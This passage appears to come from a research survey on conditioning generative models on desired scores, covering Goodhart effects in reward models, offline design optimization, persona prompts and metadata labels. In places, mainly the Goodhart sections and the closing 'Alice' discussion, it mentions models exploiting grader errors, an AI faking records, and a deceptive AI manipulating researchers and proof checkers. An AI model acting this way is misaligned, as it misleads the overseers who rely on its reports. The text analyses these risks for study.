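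The method is provably consistent, meaning that the average return it predicts for a summary equals the average return the policy then earns. In a version of the two-action task with 1,000 recorded choices, the method came close to the best possible average, while the return-conditioned policy still chose neither action more often than the other. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid and often slips sideways, the method did about as well as the Decision Transformer when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer did hardly better than plain imitation, while the method still performed reasonably well.

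The consistency proof assumes that training has no errors and that rewards and events in the data follow the same probabilities as in the environment. It covers only summaries that occur in the data, so it gives no more assurance about extrapolation than Theorem 1 does. The developer also has to train four networks besides the policy: one to produce the summaries, one to propose them at run time, one to estimate their value and one to enforce the constraint. The method doesn't stitch together parts of different runs.

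### Errors in the score

A run can also have a high score because someone measured it badly. Let V be the true quality of an essay and X the grader's error, so that the recorded score is V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the recorded score is 6, the probability of each possible quality v is proportional to

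exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(6 − v)²/2)

The first factor is how common that quality is, and the second is how common the error needed to reach 6 is. Their product is a constant times exp(−(v − 3)²), a bell curve centered on 3, so the expected quality is 3, half the score. A quality of 3 with an error of 3 is much more likely than a quality of 6 with no error, or a quality of 0 with an error of 6, because it requires two moderately rare events instead of one very rare event.

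In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the variance of V and divided by the sum of the variances of V and the error. If V has a variance of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, a score of 6 implies an expected quality of only 1.2.

Conditioning on this flawed score is inefficient but still useful. About one essay in 90,000 scores 6 or more, and an essay that scores 6 has an expected true quality of 3. If a user could instead select the best 1 in 90,000 by true quality, every selected essay would be above 4.2. Asking for a higher score still produces better essays on average, because expected quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score. A user who knew this could ask for a score of 12 to get an expected quality of 6, if the pattern held that far.

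### When error has the heavier tail

The reassuring pattern depends on the bell curves. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with other distributions, conditioning on ever higher scores can leave expected quality at its average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem has four assumptions:

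1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite average.
3. X is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, so a huge sum almost always comes from one huge error.
4. The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

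Then, as the threshold t rises, the expected value of V given V + X ≥ t approaches the ordinary average of V.

For example, suppose quality again follows a standard normal distribution and graders score 99% of essays perfectly. In the other 1%, a grading error adds at least one point to the score, and the chance that it adds more than x points is 1/x² for x ≥ 1. These errors are subexponential, and 1/x² falls far more slowly than the tail of a bell curve.

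| Score requested (at least) | Expected quality | Share of qualifying essays with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.4 | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.1 | nearly 100% |

When the requested score is 2, most qualifying essays are good. Essays of quality 4 are so rare that most essays qualifying at 4 were graded wrongly, which can happen to an essay of any quality. At 20, the expected quality falls almost to zero, the average for an essay picked at random. Raising the requested score makes the essays worse long before the theorem's limit, even though only one grade in a hundred was wrong.

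Heavy tails are harmless when they are in quality rather than error. If we swap V and X in the theorem, very high scores come almost entirely from quality. Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse for errors with very light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for a bell curve, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality grows without bound as the requested score rises.

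A similar result holds for fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune a language model to earn high ratings usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed scores, a model can reach any average score at almost no penalty by behaving like the original nearly all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. If the heavy tail comes from error and quality has a light tail, raising the average score this way barely improves quality.

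### Whether the assumptions hold

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's outputs as human raters would. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's texts were close to a bell curve. One reward model gave ambiguous results on the random sequences. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for text with extreme scores, but the highest score it found was 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33.

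This is moderate evidence that catastrophic errors of this kind are uncommon in such models. The tests measured scores rather than errors, but scores would be unlikely to have light tails if the errors had heavy ones. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Scores on a fixed scale have a maximum, so they can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and the theorem's limit can't apply. Expected quality can still decrease as scores rise, as it did between 2 and 6 in the table.

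The assumption that error is independent of quality is the weakest. A grader may be less reliable on unusual essays, or an author may have learned to write what graders overrate. An AI that faked records would be an extreme case. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors seem to depend on quality, and they give an example where this dependence breaks the guarantee for light-tailed errors. In the example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Essays of quality between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a variance of 4, and graders score all the others perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the graders are unbiased in the usual sense.

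An essay can score 8 or more because its quality is that high, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion, or because a large error raises the score of an ordinary essay, which happens about once in 26,000 essays. So almost all the top scores go to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0. It should be 1, because essays at the upper end of the ordinary range need the smallest error to reach a high score. A quality of 1 is still ordinary, since about one essay in six exceeds it.

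When the grader's error depends on the essay's quality, choosing a high-scoring essay can also be worse than choosing one at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix that proves the same theorem, shows that this can't happen if quality and error are independent. For any given error, the essay's quality has to make up the rest of the score, and that requirement can't lower its expected quality. For the case without independence, the appendix gives the example of an unbiased grader whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative and grow very quickly as essays get worse. The highest scores then go to terrible essays that the grader hugely overrated.

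Gao and colleagues optimized language model outputs against small reward models and found that true quality fell after a certain point. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the reward models' errors weren't independent of true quality. Independent light-tailed errors shouldn't cause such a fall, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

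### Telling skill from luck and error

Repeating a run is the most direct test for luck. In the task with the safe action and the gamble, a gamble that paid off once fails on the next try 90% of the time, and averaging over many repetitions gives 0.9 for the safe action and 0.1 for the gamble. Developers with a fixed set of recordings can't repeat the runs, but they can average over similar ones, as ESPER in effect does. Repetition doesn't reveal a persistent error, such as a grader who always overrates long essays.

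A second, independent measure can reveal that kind of error. Suppose essay quality and each grader's error are standard normal, and the first grader gives an essay a 6. Once another grader scores it, its expected quality is (6 + second score) / 3. That estimate rises to 4 if the second score is 6, stays at 3 if it is 3, and falls to 2 if it is 0.

A second grader helps much more when the errors are heavy-tailed slips. In the example with one slip per hundred grades, 96% of the essays that scored at least 4 had a slip in their grade. If two independent graders must both give at least 4, about 96% of the qualifying essays have a true quality of 4 or more, because two large slips on the same essay are very unlikely. However, only about one essay in 30,000 qualifies with two graders, compared with about one in 1,200 with a single grader, so a model has far fewer examples to learn from. The graders'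 errors must also be independent, and two reward models trained on the same human ratings may well make the same mistakes.

Developers can also compare the returns they request with the returns the policy achieves. On 2048, ESPER won between 30% and 80% of games depending on the target, and its results stayed close to the request. The return-conditioned policy won at most about 60% of games when asked to win with certainty. Poor generalization can also cause such a gap, as when the target exceeds every return in the data. The comparison is therefore most informative about luck when the target is common in the recordings, as wins were here.

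A developer can do some of this checking without running the policy. Paster and colleagues trained several agents on the gambling task and measured how much each agent's labels helped predict the environment. The agents whose labels helped most performed worst, so the same measurement can detect labels that contain luck. A faulty score can pass both checks. If the same grader marks the training essays and the model's new ones, an essay that exploits the grader's mistakes gets the score the user requested.

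## Designs conditioned on scores above the data

A chemist who asks a model for a better molecule than any in its training data can make the molecule and measure it, or at least simulate it. This independent score makes design problems a good test of extrapolation. In offline black-box optimization, a program gets a fixed list of designs with their scores and must propose better ones without testing any along the way.

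Training a network to predict scores and then searching for the design with the highest prediction generally works poorly. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, explain that valid designs make up a tiny part of all possible inputs, so the search soon finds an invalid one whose score the network overestimates. They instead train a network to map scores to designs, which amounts to conditioning on the score.

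### One request for a high score

A model inversion network takes a score and some random numbers and generates a design. The random numbers allow it to produce different designs with the same score. To decide which score to request, Kumar and Levine use a second network that predicts scores from designs:

1. Generate a design for a candidate score.
2. Have the second network predict that design's score.
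3. Reject the design if the two scores differ by more than a small margin, or if the random numbers were very unusual ones.
4. Choose the remaining design with the highest predicted score.

A large disagreement between the two networks suggests that the candidate score is too far outside the data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the score is close enough, because both networks learned from the same examples and may make the same mistake.

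In one test, Kumar and Levine trained the model on photographs of people older than 15 and had it generate the youngest faces it could. Thirteen volunteers compared pairs of images, and the researchers estimated ages from these comparisons. The generated faces had an average age of 13.6, and the youngest was 12.2. When the training photographs showed only people over 25, the average was 26.2 and the youngest was 23.9. The model went at most about three years beyond its data, and in the second case the average face was still within the training range.

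Denoising diffusion optimization models (DDOM), which Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, introduced, use a diffusion model instead. In training, the developer adds noise to recorded designs, and a network learns to remove it, given each design's score. High-scoring designs count more. The developer hides the score 15% of the time, so the network also learns to remove noise without it. To generate a design, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

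combined prediction = (1 + γ) × prediction with score − γ × prediction without score

This is called classifier-free guidance, and Krishnamoorthy and colleagues set γ to 2. By Bayes' rule, it roughly changes the target distribution from p(x) × p(y given x) to p(x) × p(y given x)^(1 + γ). In the essay example, this cubes the 30% and 1% chances of a high score, which raises the share of experts from 77% to more than 99.9%.

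DDOM conditions on the highest score in the dataset rather than a higher one, and relies on guidance and repeated sampling to exceed it. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues chose this setting after testing others. On a two-dimensional test function, they removed the best 10% of the points, and the model still generated points better than any that remained. It performed best when conditioned on the dataset's maximum score.

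They also tested DDOM on tasks from *Design-Bench* (2022), a benchmark for this kind of optimization. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Best in training data (also the score requested) | Best of 256 designs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.971 | Database of all sequences |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.005 | 0.885 | Database of all sequences |
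| Superconductor temperature | 74.0 | 103.6 | Learned model |
| Ant robot, running | 165 | 548 | Physics simulator |
| D'Kitty robot, walking to a target | 199 | 251 | Physics simulator |

Part of these gains comes from testing many designs. The judge scored all 256, and the table shows only the best. On the superconductor task, the designs' average score tracked the requested score up to about the dataset's maximum, then the gains tapered off. When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added noise as large as the best training score to the superconductor labels, the best design still reached 79.4. Labels that noisy carry little information, so perhaps 5 of the 30 degrees gained came from sampling many designs rather than from conditioning.

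The eight-letter DNA task is also easier than it looks. The training set contains about half of all possible sequences, yet none scores above 0.439 on a scale that goes up to 1. If the benchmark withheld the better half, as seems likely from these numbers, a sequence picked at random would beat the training maximum about half the time. Simply searching for the highest predicted score reached 0.981 on this task, slightly better than DDOM. On the Ant robot task, the same search scored −55, far below the best training design, so conditioning did have an advantage there.

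The model that scores the superconductor designs is a random forest, which predicts by averaging recorded temperatures. It can predict high temperatures for materials similar to good ones that the benchmark withheld from DDOM, but it can't predict one above the highest in its own training data, so it could not confirm a new record.

Later work has tried to choose the requested score more carefully. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, Diff-BBO, which trains several diffusion models and accounts for their uncertainty when setting the score. The paper argues that training several models takes a lot of computation and that their uncertainty is hard to estimate when designs have many dimensions.

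### Repeated small improvements

A model can also learn how to improve a design, rather than what a design with a particular score looks like. Chan, Madani and colleagues (2021) tested an early example, GENhance, on text and proteins in *Deep Extrapolation for Attribute-Enhanced Generation*. GENhance has an encoder that turns a sequence into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into a sequence. Training on pairs of examples teaches the encoder to make one of these numbers higher for better sequences. To improve a sequence, the program encodes it, raises that number slightly and decodes the changed list. It produces many sequences this way, ranks them with the encoder and keeps the best.

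Chan and colleagues trained GENhance on movie reviews after removing every positive one. Of its 1,000 top-ranked reviews, 88% were positive and 21% strongly positive, according to a classifier trained on reviews of all kinds. Human raters found its reviews less fluent than real, mildly positive reviews, but about as positive.

The protein task was to make ACE2, the human protein that the COVID-19 virus binds to, more stable. FoldX, a program that calculates folding energy from a protein's structure, measured stability by ddG, the change in that energy compared with the natural protein. A lower ddG means greater stability. Of the 100 top-ranked proteins, 77 were more stable than any in the training data, and the average ddG was −7.34.

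Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, repeat the improvement step many times. Their method, iterative controlled extrapolation (ICE), works as follows:

1. Train a scorer on the available examples.
2. Mask parts of each example and have a language model fill them in, which produces a slightly different version.
3. Keep pairs whose predicted scores differ only a little, and label each pair "increase" or "decrease."
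4. Train an editor to turn one member of a pair into the other, given the label.
5. At run time, apply the editor ten times in a row. In each round, generate five versions and keep the one that the scorer rates highest.

The editor takes no numerical target. It starts with an ordinary sequence, so the early edits stay within the training range and only the later ones extrapolate. The table shows how often ICE passed various thresholds. GENhance's results come from the same experiments.

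| Task | Training range | Threshold | ICE | GENhance | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews (1 to 5) | 2 to 4 | above 4.5 | 64% | 48% | Learned model |
| Negative reviews (1 to 5) | 2 to 4 | below 1.5 | 58% | 29% | Learned model |
| ACE2 stability (ddG) | −4 to 10 | below −5 | 36% | 16% | FoldX |
| | | below −6 | 10% | 4% | |
| | | below −7 | 1.9% | 0.9% | |
| AAV fitness | below 0 | above 0 | 22% | not tested | Learned model |
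| | | above 1 | 3.6% | | |
| | | above 2 | 0.2% | | |

AAV is a virus whose outer shell is used in gene therapy. The learned judges had an advantage over the scorers because the judges were trained on data covering the full range of scores.

For the reviews, Padmakumar and colleagues also trained a model that takes the desired score as an input. Its outputs passed thresholds inside the training range 77% of the time on average, but passed those outside it only about 21% of the time. This is some evidence that repeated small edits extrapolate better than a single request, but the comparison gave ICE an advantage. The score-conditioned model had also trained only on small edits, yet it had to make a large one in a single step.

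The scorer was important too, since without it the share of ACE2 proteins below −5 fell from 36% to 6%. It helped much less on AAV, where editing began at the upper edge of the training range. Its AAV rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with the recorded ones on the training data, but only 0.34 on the fitter proteins held out from training. Repeated editing therefore still depends on a scorer that becomes unreliable just beyond the range of its training data.

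None of these experiments involved making a new protein or material and testing it in a laboratory. The DNA tasks come closest, since they score designs using a database of binding strengths, which newer methods such as *ROOT* (2025) still use. FoldX only estimates stability, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such calculations have limited accuracy. Other researchers had tested generated proteins in laboratories by 2023, but according to Padmakumar and colleagues, they typically conditioned on broad categories or a protein's backbone structure rather than on a particular value of a property such as stability.

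### A bound on the shortfall

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analyze how far the average generated design can fall short of the requested reward. They assume that each design is a list of D numbers, but that designs in the data vary in only d independent directions, which define the data's support. Natural proteins similarly make up a small part of all possible amino-acid sequences. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the reward is a linear function of the design within the support, with a penalty outside it that increases with distance from the support.

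The developer has n₂ designs with noisy scores and a larger number, n₁, without scores. A regression on the scored designs supplies estimated scores for the rest, and a conditional diffusion model then trains on these. If the user requests a reward of a, the main theorem states that, with high probability,

a − average true reward ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃

The three terms are:

- E₁ = √Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σₐ) × O(√(d log n₂ / n₂)), the error from learning the reward. Σ̂ describes how the scored designs are spread out (with a small adjustment from the regression), and Σₐ does the same for designs conditioned on a reward of a. The trace, Tr, is large when the scored designs cover the requested ones poorly. O hides a constant factor.
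- E₂ = |average reward under the ideal conditional distribution − average reward under the learned one|, counting only the part of the reward that comes from inside the support.
- E₃ = the average penalty for leaving the support.

All three can grow as the requested score a increases. In a special case that Yuan and colleagues work out, E₂ is proportional to a while a is below d, and to a² above that. E₂ shrinks with the sixth root of n₁, so halving it takes 64 times as many unscored designs. The generated designs can also move farther from the support as a increases, and how much harm this does depends on how severe the penalty is.

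Requesting a higher reward pushes the model more strongly towards good designs, but the designs may also fall further short of the request. If the shortfall for a requested reward a is at most c × a², the guaranteed reward is a − c × a², which is highest at a = 1/(2c). With c = 0.01, requesting 50 guarantees a reward of 25, while requesting 100 guarantees only 0.

In a simulation with 16 underlying directions and 64 dimensions, the average reward at first rose almost in proportion to the requested reward, then fell as the request kept rising. Yuan and colleagues also steered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, towards a reward that favored colorful scenes. Requesting higher rewards widened the gap between a learned scorer's predicted reward and the true reward, which another network defined. The images became more colorful, but their quality got worse.

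This bound grows much more slowly with the requested reward than the one in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1, which grows with 1/α. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, only about one design in 3.5 million has a reward of 5 or more. For a requested reward of 5, 1/α is therefore in the millions, whereas a² is only 25. The difference comes from the assumption that the reward is linear in the design's features. If the designs are also normally distributed, doubling the requested reward doubles how far each feature moves from its average, so the model can learn the right direction from ordinary designs and go farther along it.

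Yuan and colleagues extend their analysis to curved rewards, where the error still depends on how much the requested designs differ from the training data. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a guarantee that doesn't require a separate estimate of the reward, but the shortfall in that guarantee depends on the same difference.

### Why long sequences of decisions are harder

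Real scores can be partly linear when separate features contribute to them. Suppose a protein has ten positions, each with one good letter that adds a point, and each good letter appears independently in 20% of sequences. The best of 1,000 recorded sequences will usually score 6 or 7. Each good letter appears in 30% of the sequences that score 3 and 60% of those that score 6. A model that extends this trend to a score of 10 will put the good letter in every position. Only one sequence in ten million would have all ten by chance, but the data contain each good letter many times.

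The same example shows how extrapolation can fail. If any eight good letters together prevented the protein from folding, the 1,000 recorded sequences would usually contain no sign of it. Scores can also change abruptly near known designs. In *Design-Bench*, for example, the D'Kitty robot's performance drops sharply after a small change in the angle of one leg. ICE similarly assumes that the edits that improve a mediocre sequence also improve a good one. This is plausible for reviews, where adding an adverb can strengthen almost any opinion.

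Long sequences of decisions often lack this regularity because each action changes later situations, so the value of one choice depends on the others. In the two-room task described earlier, for example, continuing the trend in the recorded returns would lead the agent to the wrong room. Yuan and colleagues' theory doesn't cover such cases because it treats each design as a single choice with an immediate reward.

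Small errors also accumulate over many steps. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A single mistake may ruin the run, whereas a designer can discard 255 bad molecules and keep the one that works.

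## Prompting a language model for a superhuman author

A protein model can take a desired score as input, but most users of a language model have no score to set. They ask for better work in words, either by describing a more capable author or by starting the text as such an author might. The quality of the output depends on what followed similar text in the training data, and it may be lower than the model is capable of producing.

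### How context affects quality

A model that predicts text accurately has to reproduce mistakes along with good work. A programmer who has already made three mistakes is likely to make another, so the best prediction of their next few lines may well contain one.

Suppose half the programmers in the training data are experts, who make mistakes in 10% of their functions, and half are novices, who make mistakes in 60%. With no context, an ideal predictor writes a faulty function 35% of the time. After three correct functions, the probability that the author is an expert is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³), or 92%, and the predictor's error rate falls to 14%. After three faulty functions, the probability of an expert is below 1%, and the error rate rises to 60%. The predictor can write like an expert in all three cases, but it mostly does so when the context suggests that the author is an expert.

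*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI tested for this effect in Codex, an early language model for code. The researchers used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with automatic tests. For 30 of the tasks, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count. They then gave Codex 158 tasks, each preceded by three correct solutions to other tasks, three buggy ones or none.

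Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones, so an ordinary prompt didn't produce its best code either.

The gap between good and bad context grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that larger versions of Codex still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. A likely reason for the wider gap is that a larger model is better both at writing correct code and at picking up subtle signs of a careless author.

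Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts confuse the model because they are unusual. The Codex researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of code with similar mistakes.

Codex is long out of date, and the later studies closest to this one used different designs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) had models finish functions whose opening lines contained a potential bug. Across four models, the share of correct completions on problems adapted from HumanEval fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. This drop is far larger than in the Codex study, but imitation may not be the cause, because the models had to build on the faulty lines and may have lacked the skill to work around them.

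*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. When the models completed code that had once contained a bug, they were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the originals. This suggests the models had memorized particular faulty programs, which is different from inferring that an author is careless. Both studies support the general claim that models reproduce errors from their data, but neither repeats the comparison between good and bad examples.

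### Telling the model that it is an expert

If signs of a careless author make the output worse, a description of an expert might make it better. Many users therefore open their prompts with a persona, such as "You are a lawyer."

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were roles such as "mother" or "friend." Open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. Each persona was compared with a prompt that contained only the question. No persona significantly improved accuracy. Most made no significant difference, and some reduced accuracy. Personas from the same field as the question did only slightly better than others.

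Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best persona for each question in hindsight raised accuracy significantly. However, methods that tried to predict the best persona in advance often did no better than picking one at random. Much of the gain was therefore probably luck, since at least one of 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question is likely to be right.

A persona can still change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant." In every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so the effect isn't just sensitivity to wording.

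*Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favorable results. Expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally reduced performance. But irrelevant details such as names or colors frequently reduced it, even in the largest models. A fair test of an expert persona should therefore include an irrelevant persona of similar length, to separate the effect of the expertise from that of the extra text.

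### Better style and worse answers

The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. Eight were experts in fields such as math and writing, and four were roles such as critic or safety monitor.

On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The results were mixed on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of 10. Long expert personas raised the average mark by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered it by 0.65 for coding and by smaller amounts for the humanities and math.

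Two of their examples show that a persona can improve presentation and damage content. When asked for a professional email, a model with a writing persona added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list, and its mark rose from 7 to 9. The other task was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. The model correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with a math persona it miscounted the losing outcomes, and its mark fell from 9 to 1.5.

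Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona activates habits from fine-tuning, such as following a format or a tone, and that these interfere with recalling facts. The same account explains why a long safety-monitor persona raised refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, since refusing is also a habit from fine-tuning. It fits less well with the higher marks for science, which seem to reward knowledge. They respond that the science persona added no facts and only organized the answers in a way that the marking model scored more highly.

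Hu and colleagues also tested two models fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. Every persona improved these models' results in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. A user who tried only the matching expert would have credited the gain to expertise. They attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger the reasoning habits the models had learned.

A claim of expertise in the prompt may do little to improve a model's answers. People who call themselves experts online are often wrong, so the claim is weak evidence that a correct answer will follow. Exam questions usually appear alongside correct answers, so the question alone may already suggest a reliable source. Developers had also fine-tuned these models to answer as capable assistants, which may have left little ability for a persona to bring out.

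These experts were also all ordinary professionals, such as lawyers and mathematicians, whose writing is plentiful in the training data, so the requests had good coverage. If "You are a mathematician" doesn't reliably improve a model's math, there is little reason to expect more from "You are a mathematician far better than any in history."

### Labels added during training

Developers can make a request for quality more reliable by labeling the training data by quality. A label has the same meaning throughout the data, whereas the meaning of "expert" varies from writer to writer. The Codex researchers proposed quality labels as a remedy for buggy code.

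*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of training on small models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" token before those that reached a threshold score and a "bad" token before the rest. The models learned from both kinds of text and, at run time, generated text after a "good" token. This is the Decision Transformer's method with the range of returns reduced to two values.

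When the scorer measured offensive language, the average score of the model's output fell by more than 90%, from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011. The model did about as well as a standard one on a reading task. It wasn't fully safe, because an automated search for hostile prompts kept finding ones that produced more offensive text, with no sign of leveling off after ten rounds.

In another of their experiments, the scorer checked only the style of Python code, using PEP 8, a guide to matters such as spacing and line length. Conditioning on "good" greatly reduced violations of the guide. But on HumanEval, which tests whether code works, the model did worse than one with standard training.

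*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to customer-service dialogues. This method and related ones increased the average reward by 1.5% to 5%, depending on the dataset. The reward recorded whether a reply was close enough in meaning to the human agent's. No reply could therefore score higher than one that matched the human's, and an excellent reply that took a different approach would have counted as a failure.

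### Real and invented web addresses

A label can also identify a text's source rather than rate the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called MeCo, averaged 56.7 on ten question-answering benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a standard model trained on the same amount of text.

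With MeCo, a user can name a source in the prompt, even one that doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues invented a web address to suit each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for general science questions, without trial and error. The invented addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The MeCo model's score for truthfulness rose by 1.6 points, but its score on a set of easy science questions fell by 1.5.

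Real addresses had a larger effect in a separate test without worked examples. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, the address of the trivia site factmonster.com raised the score from 54.7 to 60.9, and that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues attribute a gain of about this size to the invented factquizmaster.com, but their results list it under the real site.

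Replacing every address with a random string during training gave the same average score of 56.7. The benefit in training therefore came from grouping documents by source and didn't depend on the words in the address. An invented address has no documents, so its effect probably comes from resembling real addresses. Many sites the model has seen have "fact" or "quiz" in their names, and their text is mostly correct answers to simple questions.

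Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the prompt has no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied models trained on artificial text generated from formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but they caught up when the prompt was longer.

None of these experiments tested a request for quality above the training range. Korbak and colleagues used only two tokens, and "good" covered everything above the threshold, so a user could not ask for something better. Sodhi and colleagues requested the highest label in the data. The invented web addresses were new to the model, but they described a familiar kind of site, not one more accurate than any in the data. A developer could label texts with numbers and then enter one above the maximum, but the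 game experiments suggest that the results would vary by task.

### "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher"

A verbal description can go beyond the training data more easily than a label can. For example, Adam Jermyn's essay *Conditioning Generative Models* examines a prompt that introduces "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher," who would like to help humans align AI, and presents the text that follows as an interview with her. In the essay's scenario, the answers the model writes as Alice do well on a benchmark of alignment research tasks.

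At least three kinds of author fit this evidence. Alice may be as able and helpful as she says. She may be an overconfident person who happened to do well on the benchmark. Or she may be an AI pretending to help. The likelihood of this last case depends on how common such AIs are in the world the model predicts.

To address overconfidence, Jermyn first adds to the prompt that Alice has proved 132 mathematical theorems, and includes the proofs. Few people can write that many correct proofs, so the prompt now describes someone with real mathematical ability. This raises the probability that she is good at alignment research, to the extent that the two abilities are correlated.

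To see how much this might help, suppose only one in 1,000 people who introduce themselves this way is as able as they claim, and the rest are overconfident. If every able person but only one in 100 of the overconfident could present the proofs, requiring the proofs would raise the share of able authors from 0.1% to about 9%. The remaining overconfident authors may have copied the proofs, since the theorems are known, or may be good mathematicians who know little about alignment. Longer lists of known proofs do little to rule out people who can copy them.

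Humans have already proved the known theorems, so these also can't show that Alice is better than the best human mathematicians. Jermyn therefore replaces them with a report that Alice has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment. According to the prompt, three machine proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. No human has such a record, so the prompt now describes a superhuman author.

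A user can prompt for a superhuman author without knowing the solutions, but then can't include them in the prompt. The prompt contains the 132 proofs, which anyone can check, but only a report of the 47 solutions. The user can write "47" as easily as "4," and can make up any number of checkers. Jermyn warns that an AI could have produced the reported confirmations by manipulating the researchers and the checking software.

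A report like this may also look like fiction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)," which could be a serious request to a model or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding material that a joke wouldn't have, such as detailed technical analysis of the textbook by other sources.

Jermyn's remedy is to start the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and to check them independently. If the proofs are valid, the model can solve problems that no human had solved, but if they are invalid, the prompt has produced a character who claims to have solved them. A machine can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, so this test doesn't rely on any claim in the prompt.

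The test is less informative about the rest of the interview. Much of alignment research consists of judgments that no proof checker can assess, such as which risks matter most or whether a definition captures what people want. A valid proof is evidence that Alice can make these judgments well only to the extent that mathematical skill carries over. A valid proof also doesn't rule out a deceptive author, who could prove theorems just as well.

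Jermyn assumes that the model remains accurate under any condition the user sets and that it can write original research. If so, the user only has to find the right description. Jermyn acknowledges that much of the proposal depends on this assumption, and a real model may generalize badly when the described author is unlike any in its training data.

### A title and a technical report

Hubinger and colleagues compared two prompts for the same impossible document. They used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, set to always pick the most probable next token. The first prompt was only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem." The model wrote that there is no single solution and added some general remarks about defining goals.

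For the other prompt, they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center. This time the model wrote an introduction that described the report as a full solution, with principles and strategies for designing beneficial AI systems. The prompt named a source whose reports are usually serious, much as a web address does in MeCo, rather than describing the author as brilliant.

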